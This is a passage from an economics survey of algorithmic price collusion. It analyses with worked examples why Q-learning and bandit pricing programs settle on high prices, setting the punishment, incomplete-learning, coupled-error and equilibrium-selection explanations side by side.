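Experiments with neural networks do not generally support the argument that if programs as simple as Q-learning can collude, more advanced ones will be a greater danger. Studies of Q-learning often make this argument, as *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares Q-learning with three deep-learning algorithms. Q-learners colluded in every market tested. The deep-learning programs always colluded in one type of market, but in the logit market they sometimes competed. Programs that learn the value of the strategy they are currently playing, such as proximal policy optimisation, colluded less than those that estimate the value of the best strategy.

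Frick got a different result from proximal policy optimisation. The algorithm reached profit gains above 80 percent within about 5,000 periods, but it priced high unconditionally and did not punish price cuts. It was the fastest algorithm to reach high prices in that market, and those prices were spurious in the sense of the 2023 paper.

Other deep-learning programs do react to price cuts. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) studies firms that use deep Q-networks (Q-learners with a neural network in place of the table) to price a limited stock before a deadline. When one program was forced to cut its price, its rival lowered its own somewhat, and both soon returned to collusive prices. Near the deadline, both programs undercut each other without being forced to. This suggests that the threat of retaliation had kept prices high, because a cut in the last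 periods leaves no time for retaliation, whereas programs that priced high regardless of their rival's response would have no reason to stop then. Strict theory predicts undercutting in every period, not just the last few, because if cooperation must break down in the last period, there is no future cooperation to protect in the period before it, and so on back to the start.

In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, Banerjee (2026) gave deep Q-networks a summary of the last eight periods, including whether the rival had been raising or cutting its price and for how long. Their average price was 1.646, a collusion index of 0.38. They lowered their prices when the rival cut and raised them when the rival went up, whereas the Q-learners in the 2020 experiment punish price increases as well as cuts. Following the rival in both directions looks more like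 sensible business conduct, but the design encourages it, because the programs choose among six moves relative to the rival's price, such as matching it or going one step below. A program that always matched would also follow the rival in both directions.

Banerjee's stronger evidence comes from an experiment that weakens the punishment. In a variant of the market, buyers commit part of their future purchases to a seller that undercuts the recent price by a wide enough margin, so the seller keeps those customers while its rival retaliates. A price cut that had been unprofitable became profitable, mainly because retaliation now cost the undercutting seller less, and programs trained under this arrangement charged 6 percent more than the Nash price instead of 12 percent. Prices would be expected to fall if the threat of retaliation had been holding them up. But the arrangement also guarantees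 sales to the firm that undercuts, which would make undercutting more attractive even to programs whose rivals never retaliate.

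## The view that algorithms fail to learn that undercutting pays

A program may also keep its price high because it has not learned that a price cut would be profitable. Q-learning updates only the value of the price just charged, so a program that undervalues a lower price can correct the mistake only by exploring, and in most experiments exploration fades over time. This explanation doesn't require programs to remember past prices or value future profits, so it applies in cases that the punishment view can't explain.

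### Ten undercuts

Suppose two programs without memory compete in the two-price market, with δ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.15. Both have charged the high price for long enough to assign it a value of 0.3375, which is what it earns when both charge it. They assign the low price a value of 0.2229, which is what it earned earlier in training, when both charged that price. This value is out of date, because the low price earns 0.3679 against a rival that charges the high price. But as long as a program's value for the low price stays at 0.2229, it charges that price only when it explores.

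Suppose firm 1 explores and undercuts firm 2 for one period. Its value for the low price rises to 0.85 × 0.2229 + 0.15 × 0.3679 ≈ 0.245. That is still below 0.3375, so firm 1 returns to the high price, even though the cut has just earned it more. After n such undercuts, its value for the low price is

0.3679 − 0.1450·0.85ⁿ

| Undercuts by firm 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
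| Its value for the low price | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.279 | 0.304 | 0.334 | 0.339 |

Firm 1 values the low price above the high one only after its tenth undercut. It would take 31 undercuts with a learning rate of 0.05 and three with a rate of 0.5. The count assumes that firm 2 never explores and that the undercuts are far enough apart for firm 2 to recover from each. If firm 2 explores too, firm 1 may switch sooner. For example, after six undercuts firm 1 values the low price at 0.313, and a single undercut by firm 2 then lowers its value for the high price to 0.305.

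Once firm 1 prefers the low price, it charges that price in every period, and the high prices collapse without further exploration. Firm 2 keeps pricing high and earns 0.1180 per period. Over five periods, counting firm 1's tenth experiment, firm 2's value for the high price falls to 0.305, 0.277, 0.253, 0.233 and finally 0.215. Firm 2 then values the low price more and switches to it.

Firm 1 takes longer to settle. The low price now earns it only 0.2229, while its table still lists 0.3375 for the high price. After one period, it therefore returns to the high price alone and earns 0.1180. It does this five times over about twenty periods, until its value for the high price has also dropped to 0.215. Both firms then stay at the low price unless they explore again. If both try the high price in the same period soon afterwards, each firm's value for that price rises to 0.234 and both return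 to it, so this example does not establish the long-run outcome under constant exploration.

Whether the high price survives depends on how much exploration is left when the programs settle on it. With two prices, an ε-greedy program picks the low price at random with probability ε/2. If ε decays as exp(−βt), the program will make about ε/(2β) more of these random picks on average, where ε is the current rate. With β = 0.0001, a program that settles on the high price when ε is 0.01 will still try the low price about fifty times, which is easily enough to end high prices. If it settles when ε is 0.0004, it will try the low price only about twice more, and the high price will almost certainly last.

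### Learning from prices the program did not charge

If programs price high because they lack information about what other prices would earn, supplying that information should lower prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compares programs with and without this information. Its experiments prompted Calvano and colleagues to distinguish genuine from spurious collusion. Two firms sell identical goods that cost 2 to make, to customers who pay at most 10. There are 100 possible prices, and the competitive price is 2.03 or 2.13, depending on which of two equilibria the firms reach. The programs have no memory and a discount factor of zero. They explore by optimistic initialization, starting from random values between 10 and 20.

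When the programs updated only the value of the price they had used, all 100 runs ended well above the competitive level, with a median price of 8.34 and a minimum of 5.06. Under counterfactual updating, each program also calculated what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price. All 100 runs then settled at 2.13, after about 105 periods instead of up to 4,600. The two-price example shows why. With counterfactual updating, firm 1's value for the low price would move towards 0.3679 in every period in which firm 2 priced high, so ten ordinary periods would change that value as much as ten undercuts.

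Counterfactual updating requires information about a program's demand and its rival's price, which is hard to get in a real market, so Asker and colleagues also tested programs given only the rule that a higher price never attracts more customers. For example, a program that sells nothing at a price of 6 also lowers its value for 7, because it would have sold nothing at that price either. With this rule, prices ended between 2.03 and 3.84, with a median of 2.13. Even a little economic information removed most of the excess, which suggests that the high prices in this market came from missing information.

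Random exploration was less effective. In a longer paper, *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) let the same programs experiment for 10,000 periods, then switched experiments off and waited for prices to settle. The median price was 8.03 when the final chance of experimenting was 0.01 percent, 6.27 when it was 10 percent, and 4.15 when it was 40 percent. More exploration lowered prices, as the worked example predicts, but even the programs that experimented most charged far more than the competitive price.

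The number of trials helps to explain this. In the setting with the most experimentation, a program could try a price as few as 48 times, while its rival's price kept changing. Under the exploration schedule in Calvano and colleagues' main example, a program with fifteen prices picks each one at random more than 16,000 times. Their memoryless programs ended close to the competitive price. The two results are compatible if random exploration corrects the mistake only after a great many trials.

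Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar diagnosis in a market where programs trade a storable good, with electricity batteries as the application. The programs see only past market prices and their own payoffs, and they quickly arrive at decisions that look collusive. Abada and Lambin show that imperfect exploration could produce this outcome, so it need not reflect sophisticated strategy. They also find that a regulator may be able to restore good outcomes by intervening while the programs learn, or by requiring them to learn in a decentralised way. Intervening during learning makes particular sense if the problem is a mistake that becomes permanent once learning ends.

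### Why the programs settle on high prices

Incomplete learning explains why a price persists but not why it is high, since a program could also get stuck at a low price. Asker and colleagues prove that programs that update only their estimate for the price they charged can settle on any available price, given suitable starting values. Programs that also update their estimates for the prices they did not charge, known as counterfactual updating, can settle only on a Nash price when the discount factor is zero.

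The way the programs search in this market nevertheless favours high prices. Two programs settle on a shared price if the profit from sharing it is at least as high as each program's value for every other price. All the other values must therefore fall to 3.5 or less if the programs meet at 9, where each earns 3.5, but to 0.5 or less if they meet at 3, where each earns 0.5. Since the values start above 10 and fall one at a time, the programs are more likely to meet the condition at a high price. In one run they charged the same price 22 times before they settled at 8.89. A shared price is also harder to find with more firms, and the proportion of runs that ended above the Nash price fell from 100 percent with two firms to 12 percent with five.

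*Learning to Charge More* proves a more general lock-in theorem, for any number of firms, any finite list of prices, and programs that remember the previous period's prices. *Learning to Charge More* lets the programs experiment until a deadline, after which they always charge the price with the highest Q-value. Under two conditions, all firms then charge some price p forever:

- Each program ranks p highest, both in the state it is in at the deadline and in the state in which all firms have just charged p.
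- In the state in which all firms have just charged p, no program has a Q-value for another price above π/(1 − δ), where π is the profit each firm earns when all charge p.

The ranking condition makes every firm charge p immediately after the deadline. From then on, the Q-value of p approaches π/(1 − δ), the value of charging p forever. The other condition keeps the Q-value of p from falling below that of another price before it gets there. Without this condition, a program in the two-price market with δ = 0 might start with Q-values of 0.40 for the high price and 0.35 for the low price. It would charge the high price at first, but the Q-value of that price would fall towards 0.3375, and the program would undercut once that Q-value fell below 0.35.

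Both conditions concern the programs' estimates at the deadline, so they can hold even when undercutting is profitable. The proof doesn't require p to be a high price, so the theorem also applies to the competitive price. If the programs happen to rank the competitive price first and assign modest values to all the alternatives, they keep charging it and never learn that raising prices together would have been more profitable.

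The paper also shows that lock-in can happen when the programs start with no information, with all Q-values at zero. The programs explore with the temperature rule from Waltman and Kaymak's theorem. The proof uses one possible history, in which every firm happens to draw p in every experimental period. The value of p grows, which makes p ever more likely, and the values of all other prices stay at zero because no firm tries them.

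For two firms in the two-price market with δ = 0.95, a learning rate of 0.15 and a constant temperature of 0.1, this history has a probability of about 0.45 percent for the high price and 0.08 percent for the low one, however long the experiments last. This assumes that the two firms' prices differed just before learning began. The high price is more likely because it earns more and so is reinforced faster. These figures cover only one history, so they don't measure how often lock-in happens overall or how much it favours high prices. With fifteen prices, the corresponding probability is at most 1 in 50,625. The theorem therefore establishes that lock-in is possible, but simulations are needed to determine whether it is common.

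Another result in the paper is that random initial Q-values alone can determine the outcome. It applies only if the learning rates of all experimental periods add up to less than 0.25. Two periods at a rate of 0.15 already exceed that limit, so the result has little bearing on programs that train for hundreds of thousands of periods.

### An old problem in economics

Economists knew of this kind of trap long before pricing programs. In *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974), Michael Rothschild studied a single seller who does not know the demand for a product and can learn what a price earns only by charging it. As *Learning to Charge More* recounts, even a seller who experiments optimally may settle permanently on a price that is not the most profitable. Each trial of a price that looks inferior costs profit now, and after some unlucky results, another trial may not seem worth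 the cost. A Q-learner, by contrast, stops exploring when its schedule runs out, whether or not there is still something valuable to learn.

Two sellers stuck in this way are close to what Drew Fudenberg and David Levine called a self-confirming equilibrium in 1993. Each player does what is best given its beliefs. Those beliefs are correct about what happens in play but may be wrong about what would happen if someone deviated. Since nobody deviates, the players never see evidence against the wrong beliefs. In the two-price example, both programs correctly value the high price at 0.3375 and wrongly value the low price at 0.2229. In a Nash equilibrium, they would have to be right about the low price too.

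In Fudenberg and Levine's concept, players have mistaken beliefs about what opponents would do, whereas a memoryless Q-learner misestimates its own profit. A firm that knew its demand and saw its rival charge the high price could calculate, without trying it, that undercutting earns 0.3679. This is why counterfactual updating is enough to restore competition when δ = 0. When firms care about the future, they also need to know how the rival would respond to a price cut, and they cannot calculate that from demand.

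### Mistakes about the future

Asker and colleagues tested this case by giving their programs one period of memory, a discount factor of 0.95 and a coarser list of 25 prices. Under counterfactual updating, the median price was now 6.25, far above the highest competitive price of 2.52. Programs that updated only their estimate for the price they used reached a median of 10, the monopoly price.

Counterfactual updating fails here because it corrects a program's estimate of the immediate profit from a price cut but not its estimate of the profit that follows. Suppose both firms charge 10 and earn 4 each per period, which is worth 4/0.05 = 80 if it continues forever. The program can calculate that a cut to about 9.6 would earn 7.6 in the current period, but for later profit it must rely on its Q-values for a state it no longer visits. If the highest of these is below (80 − 7.6)/0.95 ≈ 76, the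 cut looks unprofitable. A value only 5 percent below 80 is enough, and it may be left over from early training, when the rival behaved quite differently.

A program that avoids undercutting because it expects low profits looks as if a threat deters it. The threat may even be real, but the program has not tested it against the rival's current strategy, so its expectation can be partly mistaken. In such cases the punishment view and the incomplete-learning view overlap. However, much of the price increase did not depend on these expectations. Programs that had memory but a discount factor of zero, and so ignored future profits, already reached a median of 8.75 when they updated only the price they used.

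The starting values in Calvano and colleagues' experiments raise a similar doubt. Each program starts with the Q-values that would be correct if its rival always priced at random. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best price against such a rival is about 1.58, so a program that had learned nothing about a state would charge about that much in it. In the main experiment, the rivals charged a similar price after a forced cut, almost regardless of the size of the cut. Part of what looks like a learned punishment could be the price the programs started with, or learned early on when both were still pricing mostly at random. That price would still make the cut unprofitable, so this does not show that the programs were wrong to keep their prices high.

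### When punishment becomes learnable

Den Boer and colleagues calculated how low the exploration rate ε must fall before punishment can deter price cuts in the two-price market, treating each value of ε as permanent. With δ = 0.95, the trigger strategy is an equilibrium only if ε is below about 0.515, and win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium only if ε is below about 0.292. When ε is above both thresholds, the only equilibrium is for both firms always to price low.

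In their simulations, ε decays as exp(−0.0001·t), so it passes these thresholds after 6,633 and 12,308 periods. The programs' behavior matched this timing. At first, more and more pairs played "always low". Trigger strategies began to spread after period 6,633. Win-stay, lose-shift began to spread after period 12,308 and eventually reached 41 percent of pairs.

By the time a punishing strategy becomes worth learning, however, exploration is rare. Most pairs are pricing low by then, so they reach the state where both have priced high only if both explore and pick the high price in the same period. The chance of this is ε²/4, about 2 percent in period 12,308 and less than 0.01 percent in period 40,000. Once a pair reaches that state, both programs have to learn to prefer the high price at nearly the same time. If only one does, it earns 0.1180 while the other prices low, and soon unlearns the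 preference.

The programs have more chances to learn when exploration fades more slowly. When it faded a hundred times as fast as in the main simulations, only 1 percent of pairs ended with win-stay, lose-shift or the trigger strategy. The share was 16 percent at ten times the original speed and 46 percent at the original speed in this set of runs. Slowing the fading by a factor of ten or a hundred raised the share only to about 55 percent.

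These numbers limit what the incomplete-learning view can explain. More exploration teaches memoryless programs that undercutting pays, which lowers prices, but it helps patient programs with memory find strategies that make undercutting unprofitable. *Learning to Charge More* allows for both possibilities. Its lock-in conditions can still hold when exploration is long and then fades out, but the paper notes that they then reflect what the programs have learned about punishment rather than their ignorance.

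Den Boer and colleagues count a pair as in equilibrium only if both programs choose best replies in all four states. A pair can therefore fail the test because of a mistake in a state it never visits, even if each program's price is the best available in the states it does visit. For this reason, the 53 percent of pairs that ended outside equilibrium does not measure how often undercutting would have been profitable.

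Den Boer and colleagues accept, in the version published in *Management Science* in 2026, that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria, but only too slowly to matter for the firm's objective. A firm with δ = 0.95 per period gives profit in period 12,308 a weight of about 10⁻²⁷⁴, so what its program has learned by then can no longer affect the discounted profit it is supposed to maximise. The objection is weaker if the firm first trains its program in a simulation and counts profits only from the day it enters the market.

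### Whether a better program could exploit the mistake

If high prices are a mistake, a more capable rival should be able to profit from it. In the two-price market, a rival could do this against a memoryless learner that has settled on the high price and hardly explores. The rival would undercut in every third period and price high in the other two. The learner's value for the high price would fall after each undercut and partly recover afterwards, never dropping below about 0.25. That is above its value for the low price, 0.2229, so it would keep pricing high. The rival would earn 0.348 per period on average, 3 percent more than from always pricing high, and the learner's profit would fall by more than a fifth.

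In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov find this kind of exploitation in simulations, where some more sophisticated algorithms take advantage of the seemingly collusive ones. They argue that progress in algorithms may therefore solve the problem in some situations, contrary to the common fear that it will make collusion worse. Den Boer and colleagues similarly report that the first alternative pricing rule they tried outperformed Q-learning. They infer that firms would have little reason to stay with the same Q-learning algorithm, started at the same moment with the same settings, unless they had agreed to.

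A rival has much less to gain from undercutting a program that punishes price cuts. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, a better reply to the rival's strategy would have added almost nothing to each program's profit on average.

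## The view that algorithms' learning errors become linked

Some programs keep returning to the high price even though they still try the low one, unlike locked-in programs, which have stopped trying it. This can happen when two programs tend to change their prices at about the same time. Each then learns mainly what a price earns when its rival charges the same price, which makes the high price look more profitable than it is. This can happen even if the programs have no memory, don't factor in future profit, and have no information about each other.

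### Spontaneous coupling

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, by Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza, analyses this link in a simple game. Alice and Bob each have two dollars and decide at the same moment whether to invest them in a shared pool or keep them. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the two players split it equally. Investing corresponds to the high price and keeping the money to the low price. With g = 1.8, Alice's payoffs are:

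| | Bob invests | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Alice invests | 2g = 3.6 | g = 1.8 |
| Alice keeps | 2 + g = 3.8 | 2 |

Alice earns 0.2 more by keeping her money, whatever Bob does, but both earn more if both invest than if neither does. Each player leaves the choice to a memoryless Q-learner with ε-greedy exploration.

Suppose that both programs have invested for a long time and value investing at 3.6. Occasional experiments have raised their value for keeping to 3.595. The learning rate is 0.05, as in the paper's simulations, and for simplicity the discount factor is zero. Alice's program now experiments once more:

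| Period | Alice | Bob | Alice's values afterwards (invest / keep) | Bob's values afterwards (invest / keep) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps | invests | 3.600 / 3.605 | 3.510 / 3.595 |
| 2 | keeps | keeps | 3.600 / 3.525 | 3.510 / 3.515 |
| 3 | invests | keeps | 3.510 / 3.525 | 3.510 / 3.529 |
| 4 | keeps | keeps | 3.510 / 3.449 | 3.510 / 3.453 |
| 5 | invests | invests | 3.515 / 3.449 | 3.515 / 3.453 |

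The experiment raises the Alice program's estimate of what keeping earns. It also leaves Bob with only 1.8, which lowers his program's estimate for investing. Both programs therefore switch to keeping at almost the same time. When both keep, each earns only 2, so their estimates for keeping fall quickly. Their estimates for investing change little, because each program invests alone only once, too few times to learn how badly that pays. After period 4, both programs estimate that investing earns more than keeping, and they return to it together.

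Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The programs experiment independently, but each payoff depends on both choices, so the errors in their estimates rise and fall together. Joint investment then lasts much longer than the interruption. If Bob kept investing throughout, Alice's program would need about eleven more experiments before keeping the money looked better again, and with ε = 0.1 it experiments roughly once every twenty periods. In the paper's simulations at that rate, the programs cycled irregularly between investing and keeping. They mostly invested when g was large and learned to keep the money when g was small.

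### The continuous-time approximation

Random steps like these are hard to analyse directly. Banchio and Mantegazza therefore let the programs play n times as often while making each update n times smaller. As n grows, the randomness averages out, and over any fixed stretch of time the values follow a smooth path. Their speed along it is the average update. While both programs prefer investing, the values of investing (Q_I) and keeping (Q_K) change according to

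dQ_I/dt = α(1 − ε/2)·[(1 − ε/2)·2g + (ε/2)·g + δQ_I − Q_I]

dQ_K/dt = α(ε/2)·[(1 − ε/2)·(2 + g) + (ε/2)·2 + δQ_I − Q_K]

Each bracket contains the average payoff plus the discounted value of the best continuation, minus the current estimate. The factor in front of each bracket is how often the program chooses that action. With ε = 0.1 the factors are 0.95 and 0.05, so the program learns nineteen times as fast about investing as about keeping. When both programs prefer keeping, the factors are reversed.

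The motion can reverse where the two values are equal. When investing is slightly ahead, experiments raise the value of keeping until it overtakes, and then joint keeping quickly lowers it again. In the continuous-time limit, these cycles shrink to a single resting point where the values are equal. There, each action is ranked higher for the share of time that makes the opposing motions cancel out. For g = 1.8, the formula implies that investing is ranked higher 99 percent of the time at ε = 0.1 and about 90 percent at ε = 0.5.

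This resting point exists only if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g).

The threshold is about 0.18 for g = 1.2, 0.42 for g = 1.5 and 0.67 for g = 1.8. At or above it, both programs learn to keep their money. It depends on neither the learning rate nor the discount factor. The same calculation for the two-price logit market gives a threshold of about 0.40, well above the exploration rates of 0.1 or less that are usual in this research.

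Below the threshold, the outcome depends on the starting values, because the competitive outcome remains a resting point at every exploration rate. If ε starts near 1 and falls slowly, the programs first settle on the competitive outcome and, in the approximation, stay there. This may help explain why the memoryless programs of Calvano and colleagues, which began by choosing prices almost entirely at random, ended close to the competitive price.

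Coupling arises because the programs learn about some actions faster than others. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a program that learns equally fast about every action ends up choosing the dominant action, which has the highest payoff whatever the rival does. This holds even if the rival uses a different algorithm, as long as it keeps trying all its actions. Counterfactual updating removes the coupling by equalising the learning speeds.

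The approximation describes infinitely small updates, but a program with a learning rate of 0.05 moves in noticeable jumps, and an unusual run of experiments could carry it out of the cycle. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, by In-Koo Cho and Noah Williams, also objects that such a deterministic limit cannot explain the recurrent random swings seen in simulations.

The formulas are also limited to programs that start with the same values. Otherwise, the four values move separately and chaotically. Banchio and Mantegazza report that simulations from unequal starts have similar long-run averages, but they do not prove it. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) also relies on simulations for programs that explore at different rates. In the earlier example of ten undercuts, unequal estimates prevented the programs' errors from becoming linked, because firm 2 priced high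 alone until it no longer preferred the high price.

### Correlated price experiments

Coupled Q-learners are linked through their estimates and experiment at different times. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, describe a different link, in which programs come to run the same price experiments at the same time. Their sellers use bandit algorithms, which search for the best of several options by trying them. Each program treats a price as an option with a fixed average profit and ignores the rival.

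The main algorithm in the paper is a version of the upper confidence bound method (UCB). In its basic form, the program computes an index for each price,

average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the current period and n is the number of times the program has charged that price. It then charges the price with the highest index. The second term is large for prices it has rarely tried, so the program keeps returning to them. It explores without making random choices.

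In the simulated market, a firm that charges p against a rival's price r sells 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r units and has no production costs. The Nash price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. If the rival's price stays fixed, a firm that raises its price by 0.10 loses 0.09 units of sales. If the rival always matches its price, the firm sells 0.48 − 0.3p units and loses only 0.03. A firm that ignores its rival's price will mistake this smaller loss for its customers' response to its own price alone. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) explain in *Collusive Outcomes via Pricing Algorithms* that firms then underestimate how sensitive demand is to price. The price that maximises the firm's estimated profit, p·(0.48 − 0.3p), is 0.80, which is the monopoly price.

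Whether the programs' learning errors become linked depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the profits relative to the random error in each observation of them. Hansen and colleagues varied this ratio from 0.1 to 10 and ran each simulation for two million periods. With the noisiest observations, prices were statistically indistinguishable from the Nash price, and the two firms' prices were within one cent of each other in only 3 percent of runs. With the clearest observations, prices were indistinguishable from the monopoly price, and the two firms' prices were that close in 69 percent of runs. The link can therefore double the price, which in this market raises each firm's profit by a third.

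Noise matters because it gives the programs different experiences. The paper proves this for the extreme case of two prices and no noise. Each program tries each price once in the first two periods. Whether or not they try the prices in the same order, their records are identical after two periods, so they make the same choice from period 3 on. They still try the low price occasionally, but always together. Both earn more when they both charge the high price than when they both charge the low one, so the share of periods with the low price falls towards zero.

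Hansen and colleagues also changed the correlation directly. At every level of noise, prices stayed at the Nash level when both programs used ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.01, but reached the monopoly level when one firm used UCB and the other copied its price. This is good evidence that the correlation causes the high prices, because the market was the same in both experiments.

Their evidence from real prices is weaker. For 830 products on Amazon, they compared the prices of the two most prominent sellers, using the variation in new reviews as a proxy for noise in demand. Where demand was least noisy, the two sellers charged more relative to other sellers, as the theory predicts. The two sellers' prices also tended to be more correlated, but that difference was not statistically significant. The data do not show which algorithms the sellers used or what their costs were.

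### Which bandit algorithms collude

Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, extend this result to a wide range of bandit algorithms in the prisoner's dilemma. They count two programs as having learned to collude if, from some period on, both always assign a higher average profit to the high price than to the low one. They call this "naive" collusion because the programs have no information about their rival or the game.

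The outcome depends on what they call synchronicity, the share of the periods in which a firm charged a given price that its rival charged it too. Let m_H be this share for the high price and m_L the share for the low price. In the two-price logit market, a firm's average profits are

high price: 0.1180 + 0.2195·m_H

low price: 0.3679 − 0.1450·m_L

If the two firms' prices are independent, m_H and m_L add up to 1, and the low price always looks better. If m_H and m_L are equal, the high price looks better once both exceed about 69 percent.

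Two programs running the same deterministic algorithm always learn to collude, as long as the algorithm tries both prices and ignores the order in which profits arrived. UCB programs that break ties at random also end up colluding, for suitable settings of the exploration bonus. By contrast, programs that choose every price with at least some minimum probability never learn to collude in the long run, provided their choice probabilities eventually settle. This class includes ε-greedy programs with a constant ε. The condition that probabilities settle is needed because Douglas and colleagues construct persistently random programs that never settle and may collude.

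Douglas and colleagues' result for ε-greedy programs seems to contradict spontaneous coupling, but their programs form estimates differently. They weight all past profits equally, so each new profit changes the estimates less as more profits accumulate. A Q-learner with a fixed learning rate always gives the latest profit the same weight, so its estimates can keep swinging.

Algorithms that phase out exploration fall between these extremes. If the programs price at random for a while and then commit to the price with the higher average profit, the probability of collusion falls exponentially with the length of the random phase. But if ε shrinks gradually, more exploration does not always make collusion less likely, because early competition makes the low price look bad, which can later make the high price more attractive. For slowly shrinking ε, Douglas and colleagues offer a rule of thumb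 based on how much more a firm earns than when it is undercut. Collusion is likely if this gain is less than a quarter as large when both firms price low as when both price high. In the two-price logit market the ratio is (0.2229 − 0.1180)/(0.3375 − 0.1180) ≈ 0.48, so the rule predicts competition.

Firms may have good reason to choose the algorithms that can collude. In a stable market with a single seller, an algorithm that experiments at a constant rate loses profit indefinitely, so the best algorithms by the usual standard experiment less over time.

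Real competitors are unlikely to run identical programs started at the same moment, and the guarantee for deterministic algorithms does not cover programs that differ. Simulations suggest that collusion is less common in such cases, but not rare. When two UCB programs had different exploration settings, 41.3 percent of 73,000 runs ended in collusion. When one program started up to 99 periods before the other, 37.7 percent of 71,000 runs did. These runs used randomly drawn payoffs, so the percentages are not estimates for any particular market. The outcomes also varied sharply with small changes in the payoffs and settings.

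### Simultaneous experiments and apparent punishment

The same idea may apply to programs with memory, which seem to punish price cuts. In *Less than meets the eye* (2024), Lambin argues that both the high prices reported by Calvano and colleagues and the apparent punishments arise because the programs experiment simultaneously and revise their estimates slowly. On this account, the high prices do not depend on rewards and punishments, nor do they cause the apparent punishments. Lambin adds that similar prices can emerge quickly among programs without memory.

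This would undermine the impulse-response test as evidence of how the high prices arose. But as with the doubt about the programs' starting values, a response learned by accident can still make undercutting unprofitable.

### Recurrent episodes of collusive prices

In the model of Cho and Williams, links between two firms' learning errors form by chance, grow stronger and then dissolve. The firms produce at no cost and care only about current profit. In the paper's main example, a firm sells 1 − p + 0.7r units, where p is its own price and r its rival's. The Nash price is 0.77 and the monopoly price is 1.67. Each firm knows this demand function but not how its rival sets its price.

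Each firm uses two models of its rival. One treats r as a constant. The other assumes that r = a + b·p, and the firm estimates a and b from past prices by least squares, which finds the best-fitting straight line. The firm averages the prices that the two models recommend, giving more weight over time to the model with the higher average profit, and adds a small random shock. Under the linear model, the best price is

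p = (1 + 0.7a)/(2·(1 − 0.7b)).

If b = 0 and a = 0.77, the formula gives the Nash price. If b = 1 and a = 0, the firm expects its rival to match every price increase, and the formula gives the monopoly price.

The two firms' shocks are independent, so b should be zero on average. If the firms weight all past data equally, their estimates converge to zero and their prices converge to the Nash price. But in simulations that gave each new observation a fixed weight of 1 percent, prices repeatedly rose to near the monopoly level within a few periods and later fell back.

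An episode begins when the shocks by chance move both prices in the same direction several times. Both firms' estimates of b rise, so each expects its rival to follow an increase and raises its price. Because the prices then rise together, the estimates rise further. Near the monopoly price, the increases stop, leaving only the independent shocks, and the estimates of b fall. One firm cuts its price, the other undercuts it, and prices return unevenly to the Nash level. The result resembles a price war after a cartel breaks down, although neither firm is punishing the other. Average profit was 0.680 when both firms used the linear model, compared with 0.591 when both used the constant model. This corresponds to a profit gain of about 0.37.

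Convergence results describe only average behavior, so they cannot explain these episodes. Large-deviation theory gives the rate at which the probability of rare departures shrinks and the path they are most likely to take. Cho and Williams calculate the smallest combination of shocks that would push the firms' estimates a given distance from the Nash outcome. The probability of a departure falls exponentially as the size of the required shocks increases.

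Under the constant model, the required shocks keep growing with distance, and prices are as likely to fall as to rise. Under the linear model, the required shocks stop growing after a short distance because the firms' own reactions then move the estimates most of the way to the collusive price. This explains why the swings are large and upward, and why the firms move almost together even though their shocks are independent.

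The theory also shows that smaller price shocks make departures rarer under the constant model but more frequent under the linear one. A firm learns from independent price changes that its rival is not following it, so a firm that experiments less is easier to mislead. The time between episodes grows exponentially as the weight on new data shrinks. The episodes therefore matter most for firms that keep giving substantial weight to recent prices, as firms might if they expect their rivals' behaviour to change.

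### How linked errors differ from lock-in

In all these models, firms mistake the effect of their rival's price for the effect of their own. A locked-in program has too little evidence about the low price, and enough further trials would correct its estimate. Linked programs may already have plenty of evidence. The UCB programs of Hansen and colleagues, for example, keep trying the low price, but each trial gives a misleading result because the rival tries it in the same period. More trials help only if the programs make them at different times. Random experiments in 1 percent of periods were enough to restore competition between these programs. Coupled Q-learners may need far more, since a single experiment by one can change the behaviour of both.

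Linked errors also explain why the programs favour high prices. The lock-in theorem in *Learning to Charge More* applies to any price, including the competitive one, so it doesn't explain this preference by itself. But two programs that always match each other's prices compare only outcomes in which both charge the same amount, and the monopoly price earns the most of these.

Lock-in and coupling are hard to tell apart when the programs never experiment at random. Banchio and Mantegazza apply their theory to Asker and colleagues' programs of this kind, but lock-in alone would also keep such programs at a high price. Occasional random trials would help to distinguish the two explanations, because locked-in programs would eventually abandon the high price, while coupled programs would leave it only briefly.

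## The view that learning selects among the equilibria of the repeated game

Locked-in and coupled programs charge high prices without being in equilibrium. Other researchers still explain high prices as an equilibrium of the repeated game, and regard the folk theorem as correct but incomplete. The theorem allows too many equilibria to predict a price, and on this view the learning process determines which one the firms reach. Frick describes algorithmic pricing as a way to select one of these equilibria without supervision.

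Some of the best evidence for this view comes from the two-price market. The folk theorem gives no reason to expect one of that market's three equilibria over the others. Yet of the runs by den Boer and colleagues that ended in an equilibrium, about 87 percent ended in win-stay, lose-shift. A theory of selection would have to explain why that equilibrium is so common. It could also explain why changing the algorithm can change prices while the set of equilibria stays the same.

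### A folk theorem for learning algorithms

*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, by Galit Askenazi-Golan, Domenico Mergoni Cecchelli, Edward Plumb and Clemens Possnig, shows that learning programs can reach a wide range of equilibria. If the programs are patient and have long enough memories, strict subgame perfect equilibria can approximate any feasible payoffs above what each player can guarantee itself. An equilibrium is strict if every deviation causes a loss, however small. The paper proves that Q-learners can settle on any of these equilibria.

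In a strict equilibrium, the correct Q-value of the prescribed price is higher than that of any other price in the same state. The smallest such difference across all states and players is the gap. The theorem then makes three assumptions:

- Every Q-value starts less than a quarter of the gap away from its correct equilibrium value.
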